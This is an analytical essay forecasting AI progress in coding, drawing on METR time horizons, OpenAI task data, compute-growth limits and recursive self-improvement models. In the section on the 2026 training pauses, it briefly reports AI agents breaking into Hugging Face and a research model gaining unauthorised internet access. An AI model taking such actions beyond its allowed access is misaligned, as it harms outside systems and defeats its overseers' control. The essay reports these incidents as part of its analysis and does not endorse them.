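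METR's tasks share part of this problem, because a program has to be able to score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other people or agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

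This goes too far, because unrealistic tasks can still rank models correctly and show how fast they improve, and a small sample of people affects the level of every horizon much more than the trend. But Witkin is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do half of the two-day jobs in an ordinary company.

### What happens in real work

AI's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, many more than a person could write or even read. Conditions suited AI, since a port is one of the easiest large jobs to specify. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and its tests can check the result.

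Broader data show a much smaller effect on finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. One possible explanation is that developers spend much of their time on work other than writing code. If coding had taken up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same would raise releases by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude because some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed.

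Controlled experiments are scarce. In 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since. METR cites two later self-reported speedups, of about two and four times, but advises caution because people are poor judges of their own speed. It also cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos increased merged lines of code eightfold, though it is hard to infer from this how much more useful work was done.

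OpenAI has published the most detailed record of success and failure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help, sorted by how long a person would have needed. The two success rates at each date are enough to fit METR's curve roughly, taking the middle of the shorter range as 2.8 hours:

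| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five or six months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Estimating it requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks than those in the data, but Naam gets a similar result by a different method. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and Google's at nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

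Naam compares these horizons with the ones that the models' general capability scores imply on METR's tasks. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the task, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold speedup would leave a threefold gap at OpenAI, which the messiness of real work could explain.

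A stagnant 80% horizon doesn't necessarily mean that models have stopped becoming more reliable. OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide progress. The agents' success rate also varies widely by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 29% at building environments to train and test models and 25% at writing code for running models. Mixing such different tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length, because the agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

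Tasks that no model could complete have a similar effect. If 15% of tasks are impossible because their instructions are wrong, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, that would make the 80% horizon less than a fifth as long. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but he acknowledges that its size is uncertain.

### A test that counts cost

Time horizons don't limit how much a model may spend, so METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget with which an agent and a person would each improve a program by the same amount. The agent is the better choice only below that budget.

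METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, the human labor costs about $2,500 per 1%.

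Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, and each spent more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in the timing. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of their runs, while the human price is based on working time. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful. However, the agents' curves flattened as they spent more, so cheaper experiments would have helped them only a little. METR's explanation is that agents quickly find the improvements they are capable of finding, and further spending doesn't help them find the rest.

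NanoGPT has an exact goal and a quick test, so unclear requirements can't explain why the agents fell behind. The competition is still hard, because volunteers had already found most of the easy gains. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough to accept, though many were unoriginal.

If agents stopped running out of ideas sooner than people, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR suggests that if this held throughout AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated research. It would also come close to the definition of superhuman coding used here, which requires AI to do better work than the best engineer at the same cost or less.

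The cost of using AI models is changing quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, does better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The cheaper Sol came within half a point of the new Astra on a coding benchmark at a fifth of its price. METR tested neither model in the speedrun. But OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at public prices, twice the $1,200 that a person would cost for an eight-hour day at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

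### Why software engineering may lag behind contests

Contest problems define exactly what a correct answer is. A client who asks for a better booking system may not know what "better" means until they see a version they don't like, and Lee points out that people in workplaces often disagree about whether a finished job is good. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is hard to use in such cases because nobody can write a test for success in advance.

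Models also have difficulty with existing software. A company's main program may contain millions of lines and many decisions that nobody wrote down. An engineer who has worked on it for years knows, for example, that an ugly function exists because a large customer depends on it, but a model given only the code lacks that information. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by one of METR's researchers, compares a month-long task on METR's scale to a new employee's first project. A model could do such a project well and still be unable to replace the engineer who knows the system best.

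Some of the most important qualities of software also become visible only later. Code can pass every test and still be insecure or hard for the next person to change. Training that rewards only passing tests might make this worse, since a convoluted solution earns the same reward as a clean one.

There are good replies to all three points. Companies can write more detailed specifications and tests now that AI does so much of the writing, and they can formally prove important properties of their programs, as mathematicians do with theorems. They can record the decisions behind old code where an agent will find them. They can also partly check security by having one model attack what another has written. Agents have improved at real work despite its messiness. For example, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI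 to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI.

The replies show that more of software engineering can become checkable, but not that all of it can, or that skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest. METR's judgement tasks are the most direct evidence on whether that skill carries over, and models did badly at them in late 2026, after two years of rapid progress in contests.

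Hilton expects this kind of unevenness to last. In 2025 he thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman in formal domains, including mathematics, for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. Economic growth would stay below 10% a year during that time. His forecast leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which could close the gap sooner. It also leaves out a catastrophe or an agreed slowdown, which could delay progress in both formal domains and office work.

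The results so far fit his view well. Contest programming is a formal domain, and AI passed nearly everyone in it within a few years. Much of software engineering is closer to office work, but a developer who mostly translates clear specifications into code is also working in a formal domain.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts about coding have been both too low and too high, unlike those about mathematics. Steinhardt guessed that AI would be able to do several days' work independently by 2030. That looks cautious, since by the spring of 2026 Mythos could complete about half of METR's tasks that take people two working days. The AI 2027 project expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but a commenter on tdo's page noted that the best model had scored about 75%. Faulty tests could limit even a perfect model to 84%, so they may explain part of the shortfall.

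Another commenter there took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027's fastest curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. Matching that curve would have required a nearly tenfold increase within months. Mythos reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months after the curve did.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI works alone for several days (Steinhardt, 2023) | 2030 | About two working days at 50% success, spring 2026 |
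| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (AI 2027) | August 2025 | About 75% |
| 80% horizon of four hours (AI 2027's fastest curve) | End of 2025 | Early 2026 |
| 50% horizon of 24 hours (Cotra, January 2026) | End of 2026 | About 12 hours by February, at least 16 by spring |

Cotra's 20th percentile for the end of the year was 15 hours, and her 80th was 40 hours. In early March, she thought these numbers were much too low. However, all four comparisons concern benchmarks. Naam finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

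Forecasts of an automated coder mostly extend the benchmark trend until it reaches some threshold. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic set thresholds for the superhuman coder, which is more demanding. Lifland chose an 80% horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic chose one of a month and a half. At 167 working hours to a month, Jurkovic's threshold is 6 doublings from Mythos's four hours, and Lifland's is just over 12. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in the spring of 2028 and Lifland's in the spring of 2030.

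*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likewise expects AI to complete month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if the recent pace continues, or by the end of 2029 at the slower pace since 2019. Its median date for the automation of AI research is the end of 2028. But it advises against extending either trend to tasks much longer than a month, because by then AI might speed up its own development and limits on compute might slow that development down. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning so fast. The measurements from early 2026 don't yet show this slowdown.

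On real work, the interval from expert-level to superhuman has probably not begun. A median professional would finish most two-to-four-hour tasks an employer assigned, while OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half. If the median professional completes 80% of four-hour tasks, AI's 80% horizon has to rise from 16 minutes to four hours to match that, or about four doublings. This would happen in early 2028 at METR's pace, but not until about 2033 at the pace implied by OpenAI's figures for March to autumn 2026, which is roughly one doubling every 20 months. The 2033 estimate rests on two dates and a changing mix of tasks, so one more year of data from inside the companies could rule it out.

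## Whether the pace can last ten years

In software engineering, AI may not match the median professional until 2028, or even 2033. How long it then takes to become superhuman depends on compute growth in the 2030s, and compute can't keep growing for that long at the rate of the past few years.

Fivefold annual growth for ten years multiplies compute by 5¹⁰, or about ten million. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a training run in 2035 would need about 5 × 10³³. Completing it in six months would take about 380 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running at a third of their top speed. In his 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that each such chip costs about $55,000, including its share of the data centre, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. By those figures, the 2035 run would need about $700 trillion of hardware, several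 times what the world economy produces in a year.

Longer training runs can't make up the difference. Developers have lengthened their runs by 53% a year since 2018, and at that rate a 100-day run would grow to 19 years after ten years.

However, the argument from compute only requires growth this fast to last until AI has crossed the range, not for ten years. A range of 8 to 17 doublings takes 3.4 to 7.3 years at fivefold annual growth, and less with better algorithms. This condition is much easier to meet if AI reaches the level of the median expert soon.

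### Money, power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or 7.6 doublings. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that size in late 2028, so the projection already implies slower growth, about threefold a year.

The clusters for such runs would cost over $100 billion each. Epoch AI thinks developers could justify this if their revenues keep growing at the recent rate. Nesov expects costs to rise faster. He calculates that the cost of the largest training systems multiplies by 2.35 each year, which would raise it from $22–28 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

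Electricity is a smaller obstacle in the short run. Epoch AI thinks power is unlikely to hold developers back before 2028. A training run in 2030 would draw gigawatts, whereas xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer of 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. After 2028, developers could use solar panels with batteries or build off-grid gas generators, and they can spread one training run over several sites.

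Chip production also has spare capacity. A commenter on Nesov's essay estimates that AI uses only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI companies can take over more of this capacity as fast as suppliers can provide memory and packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit. They will need new factories once the spare capacity runs out, which another commenter expects around 2028.

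Nesov thinks text could run short even sooner. Many models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only a small part of the network for each token. This saves compute but requires more data. He estimates that a very sparse network needs about 240 tokens for each active parameter, compared with 40 for an ordinary one. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. The largest training sets disclosed by early 2025 held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit, so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP looks feasible, but one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be a stretch.

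Epoch AI is less worried, because models can generate new training data. This argument is strongest in mathematics and coding, where programs can check their output. Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning on such problems gave models new abilities. He cited a study in which models trained this way beat the versions without that training with only a few attempts per problem, but the latter overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The open problems that models solved in 2026 weaken his case, but they don't prove that models without the training would have failed with enough attempts.

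### The time it takes to build

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that construction times would slow growth even if money was available. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They would rather expand tenfold, see what the new models bring in, and then decide again. Each expansion takes longer than the last, because it requires building things that take longer to build:

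| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

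Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay that to around 2035. The dollar value of OpenAI's compute would then grow a little over 1.5-fold a year, and its computing power about 2.2-fold because chips would get cheaper. If training compute grew no faster than that computing power, 8.2 doublings would take about seven years, twice as long as at fivefold annual growth.

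Training compute can grow faster than total compute for a while, because a company can use a larger share of its chips for training. Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain fivefold growth for one or two more years, until late 2027 at most. Their lead times are averages, and some projects differ from them greatly. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion cluster will take four to five years. They also say the effect could be half as large as they estimate.

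### When growth might slow

Nesov and Epoch AI nearly agree about 2030 but differ about the 2030s. Nesov expects training systems in 2028 to support runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If growth then fell to 1.4-fold a year, the largest run would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which matches Epoch AI's projection. Nesov calculates that compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that without further increases in spending, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

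If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, about as fast as it did in computer chess, 8.2 doublings would again take about 17 years. One commenter thinks Nesov is too pessimistic and bases the estimate on how many chips factories can make. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips get 1.2 times as fast each year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and 8.2 doublings would take about 13 years. Chip makers could also cut their profit margins. Nesov replies that even the largest plausible cut, about 60% of the cost of a system, would save less than three years out of 22.

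Toby Ord expects the slowdown earlier, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that his predictions were more about "appreciable slowing in 2027+" than about 2026. His reason has less to do with the supply of chips than with what developers can do with them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues that most further gains from reinforcement learning will come from letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Either way, mathematics and much of coding should be among the last fields to slow down, because reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked.

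AI progress would probably slow some time after compute growth does, because developers need time to learn how to use large new clusters and can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they have. A commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. It paused training again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October,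 11 days after that pause began.

Anthropic's latest delay was still in force at the start of December. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Anthropic had already disclosed a pause of more than a month before its stock-market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that the company paused to better protect its models from theft. This may have been a separate pause or the start of the latest delay.

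These delays are short compared with an interval of several years. If compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay sets it back by about a quarter of a doubling. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, which is also about a quarter of a doubling. If companies paused for two months of every year, 8.2 doublings would take 4.2 years instead of 3.5.

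Longer pauses are possible, but companies have strong reasons to avoid them. Anthropic warned investors that delays could reduce its revenue and let competitors get ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors, but in November the company chose 14 days. A government or an international agreement could impose a much longer delay, and no formula based on chips and money can predict that.

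### How slower compute growth would affect time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI that can do long tasks. In their model, a time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that developers use for experiments:

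dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up research more. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. The main result follows in four steps:

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of the time horizon is then γ times the combined growth rates of C and A.
2. Dividing the equation for dA/dt by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If compute for experiments grows steadily, A^β ends up growing as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.
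3. If developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E both grow as fast as total research compute. The time horizon then grows γ(1 + λ/β) times as fast as research compute.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

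Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these imply that a tenfold increase in research compute makes time horizons about 7.7 times as long. If algorithms stayed fixed, a tenfold increase in training compute would make them only 2.8 times as long.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute along roughly the same straight line in both families, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

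The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month time horizon four years later than on the simple trend at 50% reliability (2033 instead of 2029) and seven years later at 80% reliability. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due four years later would slip by four. If γ falls as compute increases, as the flattening suggests it might, the delays grow further, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

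Faster progress since 2025 has made these delays less likely on METR's tasks. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, but time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continues from Claude Mythos Preview's figures in spring 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon by mid-2027 at 50% reliability and by early 2028 at 80%, both before the slowdown had much effect. The forecast may still be right about real work, where the 80% horizon at OpenAI was only 16 minutes in autumn 2026.

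### Adding researchers to the model

The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and not on how much work researchers do. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is disputable.

An appendix adds research labour L to the model, replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is about 0.67. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate while the growth rate of compute halved, time horizons would grow about 45% more slowly, compared with 50% when labour is left out. The result hardly changes because the calculation counts only human labour.

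AI could increase research labour much faster. By the same formula, if compute had been growing fivefold a year and its growth rate halved, labour would have to grow about 8.4-fold a year to keep time horizons on trend. No company could hire that fast, but AI agents might supply that much labour for a few years.

### AI that does AI research

AI that helps with AI research creates a feedback loop, because the better algorithms it finds produce more capable AI, which finds still better algorithms. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if research capacity grows fast enough to compensate.

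In a rough calculation with the numbers for OpenAI, each 1% of extra research labour makes algorithms about 0.64% (α × λ/β) more efficient over time. If AI does all the research, and algorithms twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, a 1% improvement leads to further improvements of 0.64%, 0.41% and so on. Including the first 1%, the total is about 2.75%, so the loop magnifies improvements from other sources but can't keep accelerating by itself.

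The pace could last ten years if the ratio were above 1. That would be the case if λ/β were 1.5 instead of 0.95, or if better algorithms made AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would have to roughly triple research labour. All of this rests on estimates for one company, from a period when people did nearly all the research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which it compares to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It points out that the loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be very fast even if the loop hasn't passed it. A year of rapid progress therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

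*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers, models several such loops. Each loop is made of links, and a link's strength is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the strengths of the links gives the strength of the loop. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish improvement on AI research benchmarks from improvement at a broad range of useful work. A loop could be strong for benchmarks but weak for useful work, which would speed up progress on checkable coding tasks more than on the rest of software engineering.

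### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. By then, the company had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

METR has since reached a different conclusion. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published a report on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very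 uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

If compute grew as before, all of the acceleration must have come from better algorithms. Suppose compute used to contribute two doublings a year to progress and algorithms 1.6. A pace 1.9 times as fast means 6.8 doublings a year, so algorithms would now contribute 4.8, three times as many as before. An acceleration without faster compute growth also counts against the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can't double unless compute grows twice as fast.

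METR's figure has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models, and thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3-fold or threefold.

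Other estimates are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence. A METR note (2026) bases its estimate on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that each is now 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

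These estimates are more convincing on whether AI is speeding up AI research than on how much. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and Anthropic's acceleration came as time horizons approached that length. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

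### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI researchers can propose experiments faster than the available chips can run them. If research always needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers without adding compute would not speed it up, and the loop would stop. The formula with α = 0.67 assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, for example when researchers choose better experiments or make fewer mistakes in running them. Ten times as much labour would then have the same effect on research as multiplying both labour and compute by about 4.7, however scarce the chips were.

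METR saw no evidence that compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The doubling in pace suggests that AI labour can speed up research at present levels of compute. It doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's supply grew throughout the period.

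The loop is therefore most likely to shorten the interval while compute is still growing, when even a weak loop helps because every new chip can run both experiments and AI systems that do research.

### The interval in three scenarios

Suppose AI matches the median professional in software engineering at the start of 2028, as METR's trend suggests. The table gives the interval in years from then on under three scenarios. If growth continues, effective compute doubles 3.6 times a year. In the slowdown, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year from the start of 2029, as in Nesov's forecast. In the speed-up, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, much less than the tripling implied by METR's figures.

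| Scenario | 8.2 doublings | 12 doublings | 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 6.3 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| AI speeds up research, compute keeps growing | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| AI speeds up research, compute slows | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The last row assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth. In that case, a modest speed-up makes up for most of the slowdown in compute growth. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the slowdown matters far more than anything else in the table.

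An interval that starts in 2028 can last at most nine years if AI is to be superhuman by the end of 2036. Only the wider ranges in the third row exceed that. Those ranges rest on the assumption that progress slows as soon as compute growth does. If progress kept its old pace until 2031, the 10.6 years would fall to 4.4 and the 16.3 years to 10.1.

If AI doesn't match the median professional until 2033, as OpenAI's data on real work suggest, compute growth may already have been slow for years by then. Even if algorithms kept improving at the old rate, 8.2 doublings would take 3.9 years, and 12 would take 5.8. AI could then become superhuman just before the end of 2036 if the range is narrow, but not if it is as wide as the chess record for a fixed program suggests.
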